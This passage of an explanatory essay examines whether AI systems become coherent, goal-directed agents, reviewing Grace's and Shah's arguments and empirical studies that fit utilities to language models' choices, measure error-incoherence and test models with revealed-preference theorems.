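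Grace expects a reformed agent to end up close to where it started. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire to ride dolphins. She also expects it to waste less effort, just as one driver gets further than two who want to go to different places and keep swapping seats. For these reasons she thinks reform usually makes an agent more goal-directed in Shah's intuitive sense, and rarely produces anything like his twitching robot.

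The example of the balls is weaker than that of the drivers. An agent with no settled price between ten and fifteen may have a preferential gap, and Thornley and Petersen showed that an agent can keep such gaps without choosing a dominated option. Grace's argument works better for an agent that pushes in opposite directions at different times.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace points out that after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, people still make the choices that Allais described. Becoming more coherent also takes effort, and someone can spend years working out what he really wants and achieve little else. A student who memorises theorems without connecting them to what she already knows becomes more capable but less integrated. On the other hand, companies are training AI systems to complete long tasks, and anything that completes a task lasting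 several weeks has to keep working towards the same end throughout. This is a reason to expect consistency within a task, but a system could still have different preferences in different tasks.

### From weak goals to strong goals

Shah objected that Grace had misunderstood which argument he was attacking, and she replied by distinguishing between weakly and strongly having goals. An agent weakly has goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which she equated with maximising expected utility. The full argument is then that superintelligent machines will exist, that they will weakly have goals, and that anything that weakly has goals has a reason to become an agent that strongly has them.

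Shah agreed that the last step makes sense, although he didn't know how strong the effect would be. He still doubted that an intelligent machine must have even weak goals, and found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored knowledge, wouldn't care about anything. He and Grace agreed that the pressure probably doesn't act on a system with no goals. Neither knew whether the pressure becomes substantial as soon as a system has a slight drive, or only when the system is close to maximising something.

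Another participant in the discussion thought a single scale from weak to strong was too simple. Addicts and obsessives pursue one thing very consistently, yet evolution hasn't made intelligent animals like them. Most people pursue several goals and settle for a mixture. This is a good reason not to equate coherence with single-mindedness, but pursuing a mixture can still be coherent, because a utility function can give its highest value to a mixture.

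Self-reform is also difficult because the agent must regard its loss as a loss. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, without minding either trade. By its own valuations, being a dollar poorer is just as good as where it started. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to it, the loaf is worth one apple and also two apples. The inconsistency spreads from one comparison to others, much as a contradiction in logic lets one prove anything. The agent could use these valuations to conclude that it would be better off more coherent, or that it would be better off less so.

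Grace acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't clear whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that such creatures often do. People with slightly inconsistent preferences don't feel indifferent between everything. They usually hold some preferences more firmly than others, such as the preference for more money, and adjust the rest to fit. The incentive to reform therefore seems to depend on something like Wentworth's resource, which the agent keeps wanting while its other preferences change. Makers and rivals don't face this difficulty, since an owner who wants to keep his money can judge the AI's trades by his own preferences.

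### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for coherent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model to choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and measured the strength of the preference by the proportion of answers for each outcome.

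To turn these proportions into utilities, they assumed that each outcome's utility varies at random around an average. If outcome x has an average utility of μₓ and a variance of σₓ², the model should choose x over y with probability

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

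Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, so that a utility function can represent them. By this standard, the models that did better on a test of general knowledge were more coherent. The fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately, and the largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options. Choosing by coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three options are cycles.

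The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how decisively the models chose, but the models could answer only "A" or "B", so their answers could not show a preferential gap. Shah's program that always picks the option labelled "A" would appear indifferent between all options, because the experimenters swap the labels.

In another experiment, closer to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Mazeika and colleagues offered the models lotteries with stated odds and compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the expected utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. If they matched exactly for every lottery, the model's average preferences would satisfy the theorem's axioms. But a mismatch wouldn't show that the model violates them. In the theorem, the gap between two utilities depends on the odds an agent will accept, whereas in the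 fitted model it depends on how reliably the agent chooses one outcome over the other. An agent could therefore maximise expected utility perfectly and still have different gaps on the two scales.

They found a similar trend when the models had to supply the odds themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by their chances. This is the averaging rule from Jeffrey's theory. Testing it requires knowing what chances the model gives each candidate, because if the tester could choose the chances freely, any value between the highest and lowest of the candidates' utilities would pass.

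None of this shows that the models became coherent by the routes Grace describes. It is hard to see how a model could have lost anything during training by having circular preferences about parrots and property rights. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities, which they suggest is due to overlapping training data. Models that learn from the same text could have picked up similar and fairly consistent rankings without any pressure to avoid losses.

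### Whether the preferences extend to new cases

Some of the fitted utilities were alarming, such as those suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries using a rating scale with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o again ranked some nationalities above others when the scale had no neutral option, but it consistently chose "neutral" when it could.

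A ranking that disappears when the model is allowed to decline to rank looks more like a way of breaking ties than a preference. Someone forced to choose between two pennies of equal value might always take the newer one, and so rank a jar of pennies without any cycles. A habit of breaking ties wouldn't easily explain a trade of ten lives for one, but that ratio comes from curves fitted to many forced choices, and *Randomness, Not Representation* shows how much the format of the question matters.

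Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to slightly different outcomes. They reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, with the original in the middle and whatever made the outcome desirable or undesirable growing steadily stronger from one end to the other. For example, a ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. One language model drafted the ladders, people reviewed them, and a second language model checked the order, leaving a hundred ladders.

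Each version then competed against 30 fixed statements, 20 times against each. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's version never fell as the version improved. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, Ajayi and colleagues found these pass rates:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
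| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, and the middle-sized model did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are, and that coherence doesn't simply grow with capability.

However, the test is much stricter than transitivity. A model fails if it chooses one version over the fixed statement 19 times out of 20 and the next, better version only 18 times, even though it clearly prefers both to the fixed statement. Its preferences are circular only if it prefers the better version to the worse one, the worse one to the fixed statement, and the fixed statement to the better version. So the pass rates don't contradict the finding that fewer than 1% of triples form cycles. Random triples usually contain outcomes that are far apart, where a model is unlikely to contradict itself, while the ladders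 test for small reversals between close outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure is unforgiving and add others that measure the overall trend.

Another question is whether a model will work for what it says it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these answers are still statements of preference. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was sometimes high and sometimes low in that model's own ranking.

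The rankings were consistent, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices held back for testing. But judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the favoured outcome only 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The models could do better. When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. Attaching a harmful outcome to success made the work worse than offering no outcome.

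Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent answers to forced choices aren't evidence that the preferences motivate anything else. This is a good reason not to infer hidden goals from such answers, but it doesn't prove that the models are incoherent. A model might want the outcome but give almost no probability to the sponsor's existence, in which case extra effort would gain it almost nothing. As with the husband in Aumann's letter, an observer sees only the product of belief and desire and can't separate the two. The effect of harmful outcomes makes disbelief in the sponsor a less likely explanation, though training to avoid harmful requests could produce that effect without any belief about the sponsor.

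*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also studies models' choices rather than their stated preferences. It reports that a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues compared the two and found only moderate internal coherence.

### The hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used "incoherence" in a different sense. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They ran each model on the same task many times and divided its average error into two parts:

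$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it due to bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so the error is all variance and its incoherence is 1.

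Hägele and colleagues tested models current in summer 2025 on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of the error. Long reasoning could be a sign of a hard question, so they also divided the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones. The longer attempts had higher incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

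Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. In one family of models, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent often can't take an action several times and average the results.

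Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that advanced AI will fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. RobertM replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the measure can't support this conclusion. It rates a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent, while a model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001, which hardly ever errs, counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error is variance. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

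In a reply printed with *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the research team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. A later version of their paper uses "error-incoherence". In the revised summary on Anthropic's website, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of long reasoning their most robust finding.

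*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that correlation but suggests that the questions may cause it. A short argument might make only one answer look plausible, while longer arguments could support several. Attempts with longer reasoning would then vary more regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

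Even without these problems, the measure would provide little evidence of coherent preferences. If the pizza diner makes the same three swaps and loses the same penny every time, his error has no variance, so he counts as perfectly coherent. An agent that is indifferent between two routes and picks one at random each time may have coherent preferences, but if the experimenter counts only one route as correct, its choices will show error-incoherence.

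### Agents, devices and rats

Other researchers have tried to define what makes a system an agent without assuming that it is one. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg compare two ways of describing a system. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is something that chooses its outputs to optimise a function. Given the system's behaviour, Bayes' rule says how probable each kind of description is:

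$$\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})}{P(\text{device}\mid\text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}\times\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}$$

Each probability of the behaviour is an average over many possible agents or devices, weighted by their prior probabilities. Orseau and his co-authors illustrated the method with the movements of an object in a simple grid.

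Suppose, for example, that an experimenter puts cheese on the left or right of a maze at random, and a rat goes to it all ten times. If the rat must be either an agent that wants cheese and errs 10% of the time or a device that turns at random, this behaviour has a probability of about 0.35 under the first hypothesis and 0.001 under the second. With equal priors, the probability that the rat is an agent is about 99.7%. But the behaviour would be just as likely if the rat were a device that turns towards the smell of cheese, so only the priors could favour one of these explanations over the other. To tell them apart, the experimenter could build a maze in which the rat must first walk away from the smell to reach the cheese.

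The Bayesian treatment doesn't assume that every system maximises something. With a prior that favours simple descriptions, it classifies Shah's twitching robot as a device. The result depends on which devices and agents the observer includes and on the prior probability assigned to each.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness compares predictions based on a given utility function with guessing at random. For one decision with n options whose utilities are known, the measure is

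$$\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q_\beta(a)}{1/n}\right],\qquad q_\beta(a)\propto e^{\beta\,U(a)}$$

The expectation is over what the system actually does, and β controls how strongly the predictor expects it to favour options with high utility. A rat that always goes to the cheese scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If it does so 90% of the time, the best predictor gives the cheese a probability of 0.9, and the score is

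$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53$$

If the system's action doesn't affect what the utility function values, every option has the same utility and the score is 0, which excludes some empty explanations. But if the observer allows a utility function that rewards the action itself, a robot that always twitches gets the highest possible score.

These measures can disagree completely about the same animal. Suppose three rats run the maze many times, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side. To calculate error-incoherence, we count finding the cheese as 1 and missing it as 0, with 1 as the target:

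| Rat | Error-incoherence | Goal-directedness towards cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 bits |
| Turns at random | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Goes to the cheese 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.53 bits |

The rat that always turns left makes the same mistake whenever the cheese is on the right, so its errors have no variance. The third rat is the only one that seems to want the cheese, and it makes far fewer mistakes, but it has the highest error-incoherence because its mistakes are unpredictable. None of these numbers measures circular preferences, because each rat chooses between only two options at a time, and a circle requires at least three.

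### Tests taken from the theorems

Budget experiments come closer to measuring the coherence that the theorems define. In an early one, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked a GPT model to divide budgets in choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others, and used Afriat's index to score its consistency. The model was more consistent than the human subjects, but its scores depended on how they worded the choices.

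The model they tested is now several generations old. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), four newer models, from the GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, all scored significantly higher than simulated subjects who allocated their budgets at random. Beating random allocation is easy, because a program that spends half its budget on each good, whatever the prices, gets a perfect score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that language models can look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others.

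*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the numerical score a model gives each possible label before it prints an answer, rather than relying only on the answer, and treats these scores as utilities. Every model tested preferred more to less, and their choices were highly transitive. The models did less well at ignoring economically irrelevant features of a question, which the paper treats as a separate property. Scores within one menu can't form a cycle, because any set of numbers has an order, so a test of transitivity has to compare scores across menus. If irrelevant features change the scores, whoever runs the test also has to decide whether two menus offer the same options.

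*Revealed Rationality* (2026) turns Afriat's theorem and de Finetti's theorem into tests of AI models. One advantage of these tests is that nobody needs to know the right answers. An observer can check whether a model's probabilities for Ann winning an election and for Bob winning it sum to its probability for "Ann or Bob" without knowing who will win, and can check its purchases for cycles without knowing what it ought to buy. *Revealed Rationality* also proposes using the theorems in training, which would be a deliberate version of Grace's second route, in which an agent's makers reform it.

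It also identifies a flaw in Afriat's index. Suppose a model buys two apples and two oranges when each costs $1, though it could have bought four apples for the same $4. Later, when apples cost $2 and oranges still cost $1, it buys four apples for $8, though the earlier bundle would have cost $6. These purchases violate the axiom. But if we shrink the budgets even slightly, four apples no longer fit the first budget, and the violation disappears. The index is therefore 1, which *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* describes as a sign that the axiom holds.

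A model could pass both Afriat's test and de Finetti's without maximising expected utility. Echenique and Saito's test could detect this. A language model is a convenient subject for that test because an experimenter can offer the same copy money paid only if it rains and money paid only if it stays dry, at many different prices, without the copy learning anything between purchases.

But the test, like Afriat's, assumes that one agent made all the purchases, and it isn't obvious that a language model is one agent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a dispute between researchers who treat a model as having stable preferences and others who find that its answers change with the language of the question, the order of the options or the format of the reply. If a model makes one purchase when told to act as a cautious accountant and another when told to act as a gambler, a cycle between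 the two purchases need not be incoherent, any more than a cycle between two shoppers' purchases would be. The experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the instructions fixed, but the result then applies only to the model under those instructions.
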